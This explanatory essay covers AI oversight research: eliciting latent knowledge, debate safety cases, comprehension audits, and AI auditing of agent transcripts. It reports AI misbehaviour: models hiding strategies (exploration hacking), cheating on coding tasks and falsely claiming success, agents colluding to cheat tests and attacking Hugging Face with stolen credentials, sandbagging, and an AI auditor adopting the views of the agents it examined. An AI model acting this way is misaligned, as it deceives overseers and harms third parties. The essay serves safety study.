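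The robot hand in the early RLHF experiment only had to fool people watching through one camera, and its developers could fix the problem once they noticed it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu are concerned with systems that could deceive people in ways nobody would notice. Missing evidence is only part of the difficulty. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published their work, the core problem is translating between an AI system's model of the world and a person's. The system's model of the vault might have no simple counterpart for "diamond".

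### What could separate the two models

Developers can't tell a direct translator from a human simulator using labels alone, so they also need either an assumption about how models learn or evidence from inside the model.

One possible assumption is that honest answers are simpler to produce. A human simulator has to work out the facts and then predict what a person would conclude from them, so reporting the facts directly might take less computation. Neural networks also tend to learn simple patterns first. But a model trained on human writing is already good at predicting what people think, and it may not represent the facts in a form it can easily put into words. In that case, the human simulator could be simpler.

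Consistency is another possible test, because a model that reports the truth shouldn't contradict itself. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that Collin Burns and other colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, it minimises

$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when one of them is zero. Training the probe therefore needs no labels, though someone still has to work out which end of its scale means "true". But a probe that tracks a viewer's beliefs can also get a perfect score, because a viewer who believes the diamond is safe also denies that it's gone. Wen, Ankner and colleagues found that probes trained this way reached 67% on maths solutions and 63% on misconceptions, well below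 their own method.

Probes trained on correct labels are more accurate, and there is evidence that models contain information about what is true for them to detect. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which a model's internal activity indicated whether a claim was true even when the text it produced was misleading. Burns and colleagues found that training a strong model on weak labels made the truth easier to read from its internal activity. A probe fitted to correct answers was right 72% of the time before that training and 78% after it. But a probe, like the model itself, can learn what people believe instead of what is true. If people's beliefs are right in every training case, both fit the labels equally well. Researchers therefore also need a way to tell which of the two a probe has found.

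Harris and colleagues tell the model how reliable its judge is. During training, each prompt describes the judge who will reward the answer. When the model is used, the prompt describes a much better judge than any in the training data. If the model has learned to give whatever answer the described judge would reward, it should give accurate answers, even if it is a kind of human simulator.

The researchers tested this on one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to say whether it was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned *s* points, where *s* varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt stated how suggestible the judge was. After training, when the prompt described a judge who wasn't suggestible at all, the model wrongly accepted answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions. The results varied a lot, and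 in three of the nine training runs the model kept its habit of agreeing.

This problem is easier than the vault. Whenever *s* was below 1, honesty already earned more reward than agreeing, so training included many judges who rewarded the right answer. The model also only had to extend a pattern stated in the prompts. Another experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. An AI judge rated 64.8% of its responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% without the labels, but the same model had scored 82.0% before this training. For the vault, the prompt would have to describe a judge who sees everything, and a model might respond with what people imagine such a judge would say.

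All these methods also depend on the model not trying to defeat them. Leike argues that solving elicitation would solve much of the problem of deception, because a monitor that used its full abilities could catch a similarly capable model misbehaving, provided that misbehaviour is easier to detect than to carry out. Canavan and colleagues note that they didn't test models that might deliberately interfere with elicitation. Such a model could detect that the diamond was gone and deliberately give the human simulator's answer anyway.

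## Judging evidence that an AI system is safe

After training a new AI system, a developer has to decide whether to use it. Test results alone aren't enough, because a model that merely predicts what its testers believe would pass every test with a staged theft in the vault example. Someone has to read experiments, logs and arguments to judge how much the test results show about the system's safety. AI systems now produce a growing share of this material, so the reader may lack the knowledge or time to evaluate it, and a mistake can put a dangerous system into use.

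### Research without a score

Some researchers want AI agents to take over most alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Jan Leike proposed such a plan in 2022. He hopes that hard tasks in general are easier to evaluate than to do, and the case for the plan is strongest if this is true of research. People would then need one trustworthy system that was good enough at research. They could check its ideas for making the next system safe, rather than work out for themselves how to make a superhuman system safe. Safety research could also speed up along with research that makes AI more capable.

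Agents are well suited to problems where success is measurable. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, for example, Claude worked on ten alignment failures, and public benchmarks measured its success. An agent can try many changes to a model's training and keep the ones that raise the score. But a model that scores better on a deception benchmark may have become more honest, or may only have learned to behave well in situations like those in the benchmark. The score is the same in both cases, so a person has to judge which is more likely.

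*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, is about judgements of this kind. In its version of the plan, people and AI agents study the next generation of agents and produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer puts the new agents to work, including on assessing the generation after them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could fail even if no agent sabotages anything.

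The argument uses a distinction that the paper credits to Leike. *Crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. *Fuzzy* tasks don't, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exact criteria for it. The dangerous tasks are those where people's judgement is systematically wrong.

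Many alignment research tasks are fuzzy because researchers can't safely measure what they care about. To measure it directly, they would have to give an AI system the opportunity to do serious harm and see whether it did. Instead they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, or weaker models, and judge what the results mean for the real system. Even a task that looks crisp can involve such judgements. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

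Scientists have often recovered from bad judgement, but a developer who wrongly concludes that an AI system is safe might see no clear evidence of the mistake until the system causes a catastrophe. Most nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but their mistake did little damage before experiments and a better theory forced them to give up the idea.

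### Why reviewers may miss an AI system's errors

The paper gives four reasons to think that an AI agent's research mistakes will be harder to find than a person's. The best supported is optimisation pressure. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Something similar happened in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, where the model's wrong programs passed more of the tests that people wrote after training.

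Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. The paper's example is an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, a name the model under test can see. This reason is less certain than the first, because a strange mistake can also be easy to notice.

The other two reasons matter more as systems improve. A future safety argument might depend on concepts people can't understand, in which case they couldn't find an error in it however long they looked. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to repeat one another's mistakes, so a second agent's agreement may add little evidence. The volume of AI research makes all of this worse, since hurried reviewers miss more errors.

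The paper reports no experiment comparing how often reviewers miss human and AI errors in research. It cites company tests in which models misbehaved on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that current models make false claims of success, but people caught these claims, and the paper acknowledges that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. We don't yet know whether the remaining errors are worse than those in human research.

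### Ten studies with one assumption

Even if every study is sound and honestly reported, the overall assessment can be badly wrong if the studies share an assumption. The paper gives a hypothetical example of ten studies that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave.

Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming. Each study has a 90% chance of a favourable result if the agent is safe and a 60% chance if it is scheming, so a favourable result is 1.5 times as likely from a safe agent as from a scheming one. If the ten studies are independent, ten favourable results multiply the odds of safety by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the probability of scheming falls from 20% to 0.4%.

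Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, every study has a 90% chance of a favourable result whether or not the agent is scheming. The ten results then multiply the odds of safety by only

$$\frac{0.9^{10}}{0.8 \times 0.6^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.9^{10}} \approx 4.7$$

The probability of scheming is 5.1%, about twelve times what the developer would calculate by treating the studies as independent. Even an unlimited number of additional favourable studies of the same kind would only reduce it to 4.8%, because they can't show whether the theory is right. A single favourable study that didn't rely on the theory would reduce it from 5.1% to 3.4%.

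In this example, the developer knows which assumption the studies share and how likely it is to be wrong. In practice, some shared assumptions will be unknown, and comparing studies in pairs won't reveal every connection. Three findings could each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, and yet at least one of them would always be wrong. The connections can also change. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at the same time.

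A developer could avoid combining hundreds of studies by having an agent select the few that matter most, but would then have to trust its selection. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests that an agent could instead run a small number of new studies designed to capture what the larger body of research found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the new studies would be scored on how well it did. People would have much less to read. However, if the original studies shared a false assumption, the new ones could score well by reproducing its consequences.

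The paper also proposes testing safety assessments in cases where the truth is known. Non-experts could judge research that experts can check, or agents could work from the records of a finished project whose results came out after the agents' training data ends. These tests would measure how well a review process works on ordinary research, but not how well it works on systems more capable than any that people have assessed.

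### A safety case based on debate

A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, for trusting a system in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what such an argument would need if debate were the main training method. Its example is a slightly superhuman AI system that does AI research inside the company that built it. The danger is that the system could sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results.

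One copy of the system answers the developers' questions but can't run code. Another does experiments in a data centre with no outside connection. It might work for 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and send back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The system learns to be honest through prover–estimator debate, and this training continues while it is in use. The argument has four claims:

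| Claim | Main requirement | Role of human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies | Neither debater avoids a winning strategy to stop training from reinforcing it | Researchers judge the evidence for this |
| The system then makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases | The rules favour honest answers, and verdicts reward correct ones | Direct: debates end in human verdicts or predictions of them |
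| The error rate stays low during use | Training continues on new questions | Direct: the new debates also need verdicts |
| Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm | The setting tolerates some mistakes | People judge what the system could do |

The second and third claims depend on what Buhl and colleagues call good human input. Human verdicts can be imperfect, but they must be reliable enough on the questions that debates reach. Irving's proposal for tolerating a share of human errors could make this requirement easier to meet, if that share could be estimated. For the third claim, new research also raises new questions, and judges who were reliable during the original training may be less reliable on them.

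Better verdicts wouldn't establish the first claim. A model might deliberately avoid a strong argument during training, so that training never rewards it and people never learn of it. This is called *exploration hacking*. To test for it, developers could stop training one debater, keep training its opponent, and see whether the first debater's reward falls. If it doesn't, the first debater was probably already using its best arguments. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get strong guarantees against exploration hacking.

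The fourth claim relies on each individual mistake being fairly harmless. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with a fully aligned system would grow no faster than

$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}$$

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, *k* is the delay before retraining can correct the system, and *T* is the number of decisions. Four times as many decisions would only double this limit, so the average loss per decision would halve. But retraining can't correct a mistake that the judges make as well, so the guarantee weakens if human verdicts have systematic errors.

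Buhl and colleagues think that AI research under these conditions is plausibly low-stakes, which seems right for most research questions. If the system gets 1% of 1,000 design questions wrong, the ten errors may waste some computing time. The stakes are much higher if one of these errors is a report that the next model is safe to release. A developer could exclude such reports from the system's work, but they are a large part of what automated alignment research is supposed to produce.

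Buhl, Pfau and Irving, three of the sketch's four authors, later worked with Bowkis on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which identifies a further gap. Most existing oversight protocols assume that the answers to smaller questions combine in a simple way. But in a safety assessment, each answer is a probability, and somebody has to judge how the answers depend on one another. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that anyone could make a strong safety case from their sketch today. Its main use is to show which assumptions still need evidence.

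### Making researchers explain their work

People can also fail to understand AI research because there is too much of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, argues that the amount of AI work will exceed what people can oversee long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. It quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

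The paper also has data on code review in 224 organisations with public AI projects. From early 2024 to mid-2026, regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Reviewers may be putting in as much effort as before, since the same number of comments on 183% more code would lower the rate to 35%. Either way, each line now gets less human attention. The same is probably true inside AI companies, whose code the study couldn't include.

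The proposed remedy resembles a doctoral oral examination. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it at short notice. A meeting might last ninety minutes. The researchers may use software to find and display their work, but they can't have an AI system answer for them.

The people who approved the work must show that they thoroughly understand its design, how its software behaves, and why they made their main decisions. They must also know the findings and the analysis of the results well. They don't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already knows. No one person has to know everything, but at least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. They must have understood the work when they approved it, so studying it just before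 being questioned doesn't count.

If a team fails the audit, the company must pause every release that depends on the team's work, including internal use, until auditors confirm that the team has corrected the problem. A team with smaller gaps passes on the condition that it fixes them by a deadline. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release systems and has to withdraw the affected ones and add safeguards. If a team postpones the meeting, the same restrictions apply until it takes place, and an appeal doesn't lift them. The company doesn't punish individuals for a failed audit, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

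Auditors need to examine only a sample. If people fail to understand a share *f* of a company's projects, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

With *f* at 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. At 5%, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss the one badly understood project that matters most. To catch that project, auditors would have to pick projects by importance.

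Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading company. They also apply their strictest standard to how an experiment works and a looser one to what its results mean, which is a weakness when judging safety. A team could explain every line of its code and still greatly overestimate how much it can conclude about scheming from a favourable result. And because each audit covers one piece of work, it could miss an assumption that many projects share.

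The auditors would need extensive access. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit "embedded evaluators" with access similar to an employee's, although neither company has agreed to tests of its staff's understanding. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, which it will pay directly and already runs a joint business group with. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An auditor who could halt a client's release would be under even more pressure than an embedded evaluator.

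Comprehension audits are meant to complement scalable oversight. The paper claims that no leading AI company is documented as using scalable oversight protocols in production, though it cites no survey of company practice. Companies do have AI systems review code, but an AI review can replace a person's understanding as easily as support it.

### Records too long for people to read

In August 2026, investigators had to rely on AI readers to find out what had gone wrong at OpenAI. About 1,200 OpenAI agents had worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests and, in the process, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited the research nonprofit METR to investigate. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

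*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the three investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long, and a message board with 1.2 million file fragments. If the transcripts averaged just a million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need around 50 hours for each, or more than 30 years of full-time work for all of them. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis instead.

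Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR warned that its AI analysts were often unreliable, that they might have made errors nobody caught, and that their biases had probably affected the investigators' own impressions. The team hadn't noticed GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred".

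It did notice a systematic error. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In an example that Semafor describes, one AI analyst did not clearly identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second analyst suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, partly because the agent had "approval from the board". This was the message board where the agents were planning the attack. Using a second copy to check the first made the account less accurate here, as one would expect when two readers share a bias.

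Some of METR's findings are safer to rely on than others because people can check them more easily. If an AI analyst reports that an agent used stolen credentials, a person can open that transcript, but to be sure that no agent did so, a person would have to read every transcript. Investigating a known attack mostly requires findings that people can look up, whereas an assessment that a system is safe depends much more on the claim that the transcripts contain nothing bad.

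Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they examined. He mainly concluded that no good methods exist for understanding what large groups of agents are doing and why. According to Mother Jones, he had no strong reason to think the analysts would sabotage this investigation, but he expects that to change.

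Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on a METR collection of transcripts in which human reviewers had already labelled the misbehaviour. When the auditors were set to raise a false alarm on 5% of innocent transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. Most of the sandbagging came from models instructed to sabotage their tasks, so it may differ from sandbagging that a model attempts on its own.

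Even these good results would leave people with a lot of work. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The auditor would catch 80 of them but also flag 495 transcripts that contain none. Only 14% of its 575 reports would be correct, so people would have to examine about seven to find one real case. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't suitable when catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

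For rare misbehaviour, even the second use requires caution. An investigator can estimate the true share of bad transcripts from the share that the auditor flags:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

In the example, this gives (5.75 − 5)/(80 − 5), or the correct 1%. But if the auditor's false-alarm rate on the new transcripts is actually 4%, the same 575 reports mean 2.3% of the transcripts are bad. To find the actual false-alarm rate, people would have to recheck a sample of transcripts that appear to contain no misbehaviour, and they would wrongly class a transcript as good if they overlooked misbehaviour in it.

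### Yudkowsky and Irving

People disagree deeply about whether humans can manage all this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, argued about it for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky opening with the claim that aligning superintelligent AI is probably beyond current human institutions, or any much like them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

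Yudkowsky's best argument against relying on better oversight is that people may get no second chance. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement he co-wrote, argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, and that a superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals of its own, and the wrong ones. It predicts human extinction if researchers build such a system with anything like today's methods. On this view, success with weaker systems is little comfort, because people can survive their mistakes about those. Irving accepts part of this argument. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which he co-wrote, also says that developers can't count on correcting a wrong safety assessment after acting on it.

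Irving's best reply is that researchers can break the problem into specific assumptions and work on each separately. The debate safety case requires evidence that the model isn't holding back good strategies and that the verdicts are mostly right. It doesn't require anyone to define scheming or discover the model's true goals. In an online discussion, Irving says that for debate to work, an argument must be stable and compact, and the first debater must know how to answer the claims in it correctly. Any of these requirements could turn out to be too demanding, but researchers can investigate each one before superintelligence exists. Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, add that partial progress would be valuable even if AI agents end up doing most alignment research, because it would help people evaluate the agents' solutions.

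The two positions partly concern different systems. The safety case assumes a system that isn't extremely superhuman, so it could succeed without refuting Yudkowsky's claim about superintelligence. To get from such a system to superintelligence, developers would have to repeat the assessment for each new generation, with help from the previous one. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be 18%. The risk could be higher because a dangerous system that passed would help assess its successor, or lower if each generation gave people better ways to check the next.

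Experiments could weaken Irving's case more easily than Yudkowsky's. Irving wants more debates with human participants and more questions designed to produce obfuscated arguments, because he thinks most experiments since the original work have been too weak to detect such arguments. If honest debaters often lost on these questions, debate would look unreliable even for systems well short of superintelligence. If they usually won, Yudkowsky could still reply that the debaters were far less capable than the systems he worries about.
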